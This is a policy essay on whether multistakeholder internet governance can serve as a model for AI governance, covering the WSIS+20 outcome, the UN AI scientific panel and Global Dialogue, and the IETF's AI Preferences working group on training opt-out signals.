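Afnic, the French domain registry, says that in the last weeks of negotiation, objections to one draft covered several dozen paragraphs, and a compromise fourth version was received little better. The president of the General Assembly then intervened, and governments adopted the text by consensus on 17 December 2025.

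The three bodies did well on internet governance. Governments agreed in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". They named civil society and the technical and academic communities among those who should be fully involved, but kept the old qualification about "respective roles and responsibilities". They also made the IGF a permanent UN forum with a continuing secretariat, and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for it.

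The four paragraphs on AI are much less substantive. Governments "note the approaches" to AI governance in the Compact, whereas the Zero Draft had them "reaffirm" a single approach. In UN drafting, noting something does not commit anyone to supporting it, so the text became weaker on the point the Internet Society had wanted to strengthen, and the society's preferred sentence does not appear. Most of the rest is about training and access to computing power for developing countries, for which governments promise to use existing UN "and multi-stakeholder mechanisms".

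Governments did not adopt the IAB's July request as worded. They listed the technical community, academia and civil society in the text on the internet, but referred only to "all relevant stakeholders" in the text on AI. The IAB's second request nearly succeeded. The outcome document describes the IGF as a platform for dialogue among all stakeholders and refers to discussions there on "Internet governance and emerging technologies", but it omits the words "including AI", and its AI paragraphs do not mention the IGF. The IGF can therefore discuss AI, but governments gave it no particular standing on the subject.

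Governments also changed the IGF slightly. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation that followed the talks, reported a late dispute over whether to create a segment for governments. Members of the Group of 77 worried that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shape decisions that affect developing countries. The EU and others wanted to protect the multistakeholder principles that had developed since the World Summit. As a compromise, governments asked the IGF to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders", but did not say how it would run.

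In this dispute, the IAB considers a process inclusive when engineers, academics and civil society can take part alongside governments, while many developing countries consider it inclusive when their governments have the same say as richer ones. A UN body gives them that equal say almost automatically, unlike an open mailing list.

### The panel, the Dialogue and who took part in Geneva

Before the WSIS+20 talks ended, governments had already settled the more consequential question of how the UN's AI bodies would work. The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), on 26 August, five weeks after the IAB's first letter. The resolution applies only to non-military AI.

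The scientific panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel produces one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. An internet engineer could apply, but the resolution reserves no seats for the technical community. Like IETF participants, panel members speak for themselves, but nobody needs a government's approval to join the IETF.

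The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, with a plenary for all groups and a high-level segment for governments. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary.

The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with about 1,500 participants, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (*首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行*, 2026). It was open to all 193 member states and to the private sector, academia and civil society, among others. The UN's website for the event, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, had registration pages for attendees and speakers. The agenda covered AI's opportunities and impacts, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. Guterres told the opening session that the Dialogue for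 the first time gave every country a chance to take part.

Outside groups took part in the Dialogue. The Association for Progressive Communications' *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) records that Raman Jit Singh Chima spoke for a civil society network during the governmental segment on the second day. Companies and academics also contributed, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and the scientific panel presented its first report, which it had completed in three months. The Dialogue therefore met a good part of what the IAB had asked for in July 2025 on access to the discussion, even though its rules did not include the technical community.

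Meanwhile, the internet bodies had turned to other subjects. In 2026 the Internet Society published posts on its priorities for carrying out the WSIS+20 outcome and on the cancellation of RightsCon, a large digital rights conference. A week after the Dialogue, it published another on the need to rethink the UN's annual WSIS Forum. In Mumbai that March, ICANN's Carlos Reyes defended slow deliberation but made no proposal for AI.

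Their next opportunity is the 2027 meeting in New York, which will be less open. Under the August 2025 resolution, the two co-chairs will lead talks among governments "to agree on common understandings" about which parts of international AI governance deserve priority. The co-chairs must take contributions from other stakeholders into account, but only governments will decide what is agreed. The results will go to that year's high-level review of the Compact, where the UN General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. Governments agreed in December 2025 that the review would draw on input from the IGF.

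## Whether internet governance is a workable model for AI

Two writers who spent years in the internet's institutions have tried to explain, more precisely than the IAB did, what AI governance could learn from those institutions.

Konstantinos Komaitis, who signed the open letter of July 2024, had worked for the Internet Society for almost ten years. *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (Komaitis, 2023) draws three lessons. The first is that no single government or company can answer the questions AI raises, so everyone with a stake has to work on them together, in an arrangement flexible enough that mistakes can be corrected. The second is that developing countries need to be involved from the start, because the internet's digital divide opened early and proved hard to close. The third is that civil society needs to be included, because in internet governance it reminded states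 of human rights and companies of their users' freedoms.

The other writer founded the Arab World Internet Institute and has served on the boards of ICANN, the Internet Society and AfriNIC, Africa's internet address registry. In Asia News Network's *Inclusivity critical for AI governance* (2025), a China Daily commentary timed to an internet conference in Wuzhen, this writer credits the internet's stability to inclusive governance. The writer argues that AI rules written without input from developing regions will fail there because they will overlook those regions' limits in infrastructure, skills and institutions.

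The strongest part of the case seems to be that last point, that people who write rules miss things the people affected would have told them. It doesn't depend on AI resembling the internet. But it supports UN processes about as well as it supports the IETF's, and the former board member uses it to praise the General Assembly's resolution on AI. Both writers know the institutions well and have reason to think well of them. Neither identifies a decision about the internet that went better because of who took part, or explains how a decision reached this way would bind an AI company.

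### Doubts from insiders

Vint Cerf was more cautious at the Internet Governance Forum in December 2024. According to the transcript, IGF's *From Internet Openness to AI Openness* (2024), he thought the standardisation that made the internet useful might not suit AI, "at least not yet". Large models work very differently from one another. Their value lies in their training material and design, which companies largely treat as proprietary, so being able to use an AI system does not mean being able to see inside it. The moderator, Luca Belli, said that most AI systems do not interoperate and that a few large corporations develop the most advanced ones.

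Cerf made one exception for AI agents, systems that take actions for their users. He thought standards could help them exchange precise instructions and avoid the ambiguity of ordinary language. People were building such standards by the 2025 forum, and in IGF's *WS 187 Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025) he said they partly answered the question of interoperability. He named an agent-to-agent protocol and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data. He had picked out the same area six months earlier, so his position had changed less than it might seem. Developers can also keep their agents' inner workings secret while the agents exchange messages.

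Cerf recommended that regulation concentrate on applications and the risks they pose to users. In his view, a provider of medical or financial advice, for instance, should have to show that it took widely accepted steps to reduce risk, and should face liability. Cerf is a vice president of Google, so he has a commercial interest in what gets regulated. People without that obvious interest also support this view. Alejandro Pisanty, a veteran of internet governance, warned at both sessions that broad rules aimed at chatbots could hold back unrelated work such as molecular modelling.

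Pisanty also asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would meet with their users and possible competitors and agree to limit themselves. ICANN is the best-known success of multistakeholder governance, but he said domain name companies agreed to join it because they feared that the US government would otherwise impose strong competition rules.

William Drake did not expect American and Chinese AI companies to join an "AI engineering task force" and "hum their support for voluntary international standards" (participants in IETF meetings sometimes hum to show their opinion). He told the 2025 session that telephone networks had needed common rules to connect, which gave states a reason to agree even when they wanted different things. He was unsure which parts of AI create a similar need. Roxana Radu added that AI companies tend to set standards alone, through the interfaces to their own products, whereas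 internet engineers negotiate them.

Andrew Sullivan, then head of the Internet Society, told Politico that governments were failing to deal with concentrated economic power because they treated it as a technical matter (Robertson 2024, *5 questions for the Internet Society’s Andrew Sullivan*). He called it "a corporate behavior issue" and said the United States had an antitrust problem. He was talking about technology markets generally, not AI in particular. If the same is true of AI, much of the remedy is competition law, which no standards body can apply.

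### Charles Mok and Sophia Bekele

In early 2026 Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society, argued in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* against looking for an "alignment" between the two fields. He described internet governance as the product of unusual luck. The US government wanted to hand over the job of administering names and addresses, and a community of engineers was ready to take it on. Names also have to be unique, so someone must coordinate them, and the fees from them pay for the institutions.

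Mok wrote that people wanted a single internet, but hardly anyone wants a single AI, and most governments would like more competing systems, including their own. He still wanted AI governance to share power more widely and make decisions from the bottom up, though he thought this would be harder than it was for the internet because large companies already dominate AI.

Sophia Bekele replied in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. Her company had applied to run .africa and fought ICANN over it through the independent review process, in which outside panels examine whether ICANN has followed its bylaws. By her account, applicants have filed more than a dozen such reviews since 2012, spending millions of dollars on legal fees, and winning often changed little. Her company won its review but did not get a trial of its evidence. Another applicant won, and ICANN had to pay $235,000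 in fees, but the applicant still did not get .inc, .llc or .llp. A case over .persiangulf had run for eleven years when it emerged that the company behind it had ceased to exist in 2018.

Bekele chose these examples and is a party to one of the disputes, and the last example reflects at least as badly on the claimant as on ICANN. Even so, the gap between winning a review and getting a remedy is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy ICANN, because an AI regulator's mistakes could harm people much more than losing a domain name would.

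Mok and Bekele disagree less than her reply suggests. Mok answered that he had never proposed ICANN as a model for AI, and Bekele then quoted his July 2024 post calling it a "potential model". Both now reject copying it. Mok mainly wants more people to share in decisions, while Bekele wants a body that can examine misconduct and act on it.

### Why networks follow a standard and AI companies might not

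A network operator that ignores the protocol everyone else uses can no longer exchange traffic with other networks. Its customers lose access to most of the internet, notice quickly and leave. Nobody has to inspect or fine the operator, which is why the IETF can manage without the power to enforce its standards.

If an AI company skips an expensive safety test, its product works as before and customers probably can't tell. The company saves money, releases earlier and may win business from a rival that ran the test. If the product later causes harm, much of the damage falls on other people.

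The following numbers are illustrative. Two networks each gain 10 if they connect to each other and 3 if they reach only their own customers. Adopting the shared protocol costs each network 1. Two AI companies each start with 10, and running a safety test costs 3. A company that skips the test while its rival runs it takes 2 of the rival's business. Each company that skips also creates a risk of accidents, which costs each company 2 in lost public trust.

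| | Two networks and a shared protocol | Two AI companies and a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the rule | 9 each | 7 each |
| One ignores it | 3 for the one that ignores it, 2 for the other | 10 for the one that ignores it, 3 for the other |
| Both ignore it | 3 each | 6 each |

Once both networks use the protocol, an operator that drops out reduces its payoff from 9 to 3. The hard part is getting started, because a network that adopts the protocol alone gets 2 instead of 3.

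If its rival runs the test, an AI company gets 10 by skipping it and 7 by running it. If the rival skips the test, the company gets 6 by skipping it and 3 by running it. Each company does better by skipping whatever the other does, so both skip and get 6, although both would prefer the 7 they would get if both ran the test. Even if they discussed the matter openly and sincerely agreed to run the test, each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

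A fine of 4 changes this, because skipping the test then pays 6 or 2, less than the 7 or 3 from running it. But the fine works only if someone detects the violation. If inspectors catch half the companies that skip, the expected fine is 2 and skipping pays 8 when the rival complies, so the fine would have to exceed 6 to make testing the better choice.

Real companies face other pressures. Some customers will pay for evidence of safety, and liability of the sort Cerf recommends makes it more expensive to skip safety measures. The internet also has rules that mainly protect other operators' networks, such as filtering out traffic with forged addresses, and some operators still don't follow them. The useful distinction is therefore between rules that a company follows for its own benefit and rules that it would rather leave to its competitors, and AI and the internet each have both kinds.

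Protocols for AI agents are mostly self-enforcing, since an agent that uses its own private format can't work with the others. A common format for recording where training material came from is similar, at least as a technical task. Open groups of engineers are good at this work. But testing a model for dangerous abilities, or proving that a medical system is safe, costs the developer money and mainly protects others, so somebody needs the power to require it. Pisanty pointed out that governments already have rules for medical devices and for what public bodies may buy, and could extend them to AI without creating a new institution.

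Some tasks can be split. An open group could write a test for AI risks, for example, and a regulator could require companies to take it. Yik Chan Chin, who works with the IGF's policy network on AI, told the 2024 session that countries could keep different laws but share ways of classifying and evaluating AI risks. According to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), Andrew Campling, speaking from the audience in 2025, thought that social media offered better lessons than the internet's infrastructure. He had in mind a legal duty of care towards users.

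### The AI Preferences working group

The IETF has tried its own method on one AI problem. Many publishers and authors object when developers train models on their work without permission or payment (Nottingham, 2025, *IETF setting standards for AI preferences*). The IETF chartered the AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) on 7 January 2025, according to the history in its *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Mark Nottingham, who co-chairs the group, wrote that the IETF takes no position on the legal questions.

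Websites already use a file named robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. To keep a site out of AI training, its owner has to list each company's crawler separately and keep the list up to date. AIPREF is designing a signal about what people may do with a page after they have collected it.

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft dated 19 August, sets out the signal. It covers two uses so far. "AI model training" means changing the learned parameters of a model that generates content. "Search" means choosing pages and linking users to them, but not summarizing them. A site that allows search but not training would publish the line "train-ai=n, search=y", either in robots.txt or in the information its server sends with each page. If the site does not mention a use, its preference counts as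 unknown, and the recipient decides what to do. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies.

Compliance with the signal is voluntary. Keller and Thomson write that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences" and that preferences are not a security mechanism. The server delivers the page either way, so a crawler that ignores the signal gets more training data than one that respects it. The group's IETF charter also excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training. A publisher who uses the signal cannot tell from it whether a developer followed it.

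The group leaves the signal's legal force to each country. The draft is meant to work both where such a statement creates obligations and where it does not, and it leaves exceptions to copyright as they are. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026), one participant in April wanted the text to make a website's terms of use legally prevail over the signal. Others objected that this would cause trouble across jurisdictions, and one said that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal instruments. Supporters of libraries and universities wanted the draft to list purposes such as research and accessibility, so that cautious institutions would not read the signal as a ban.

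The European Union supplies some of the missing pressure on AI developers. Alissa Cooper, a former IETF chair, reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that most of the largest American and European model developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to respecting machine-readable preferences. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Cooper also reports that work on the code was part of the reason AIPREF was created.

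#### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

The IETF group planned to finish in August 2025. It thought it was close, but then many new participants joined and deep disagreements became clear. The chairs' slides from that November, *AI Preferences*, record "WGLC failed", meaning that the draft did not pass the working group's last call. The chairs moved the deadline to August 2026 and said they could not foresee whether the group would meet it.

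In March 2026 Nottingham reported that the group had removed many of the contentious terms, and that it made progress at its special meetings but little between them (IETF, 2026). The August draft still opens with a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. Cooper found that by early November the group had largely settled what "search" means, but was still adjusting the wording on training and arguing over how to treat pages that a finished model looks up to answer a question. Publishers care a great deal about that last use because a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never visit the site.

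On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a short draft of his own, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support it, before the IETF working group had considered it. Cooper says that support will come by 2027. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* would let a site refuse AI training by every participating company with a few lines in the existing robots.txt format, which many crawlers already in use could read. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, but Cooper expects it may become the standard in practice because these companies are so large.

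The episode supports both sides. Kelley's draft uses the definition of training that AIPREF had worked out, so nearly two years of open argument produced something that companies wanted. But the companies chose which part to adopt and left out search, although Google and Microsoft run almost the whole web search market and could have given every site a simple way to allow search while refusing training.

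The companies also apply the signal differently, which is the kind of confusion a common vocabulary was supposed to prevent. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* presents it as a "voluntary effort" about training. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Google will also apply it to grounding, in which the Gemini model draws on web pages to support an answer. Some sites will lose their Microsoft opt-out in March 2027 unless they switch from its older controls.

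AIPREF is also poor evidence for the IAB's claim that multistakeholder models handle fast-moving technology well. Its members have spent nearly two years on a signal that nobody has to obey, while the main use of web content shifted from training towards looking up pages on demand. The question is hard, with real money at stake, and governments might well have been slower. But agreeing on limits to AI models themselves would be much harder.

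### Who has the time to take part

Critics such as the Global Digital Justice Forum say that open processes let large companies dominate. The IETF's participation figures give this some support, since over half of its participants work in industry and they come from 77 countries, compared with the UN's 193 member states. But participation figures don't show whose arguments changed a text.

AIPREF shows in more detail how much time and travel participation can take. The group has met in Brussels, Zürich and Toronto in addition to the IETF's regular meetings, and it planned another meeting in London for the summer of 2026. The April meeting lasted three days. People can join remotely, but following the mailing list and successive drafts still takes up much of someone's working time. Cooper says Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have participated actively, while OpenAI has contributed little.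 Small publishers can seldom spare anyone for this work. If Bekele's figure is right, a formal challenge at ICANN costs more than most small organisations could pay.

The institutions reply that the IETF is open to anyone, that its chairs weigh arguments instead of counting supporters, and that a cap keeps any one employer from dominating the choice of leaders.

AIPREF's failed last call supports this reply better than any of those rules do. People who joined late stopped a draft that the regulars thought was nearly finished. Small publishers' loss of visitors to AI answers and the libraries' concerns both got onto the agenda in April. One participant objected to giving publishers more control, saying that restricting what people do with published information goes against the basic bargain of the open web. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, also defended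 automated access to public pages on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

The open process gave these groups a real chance to delay a text they disliked, but much less influence over what companies deployed. Even if a publisher persuaded everyone on the mailing list, it would still have to wait for Google to act on what was agreed.
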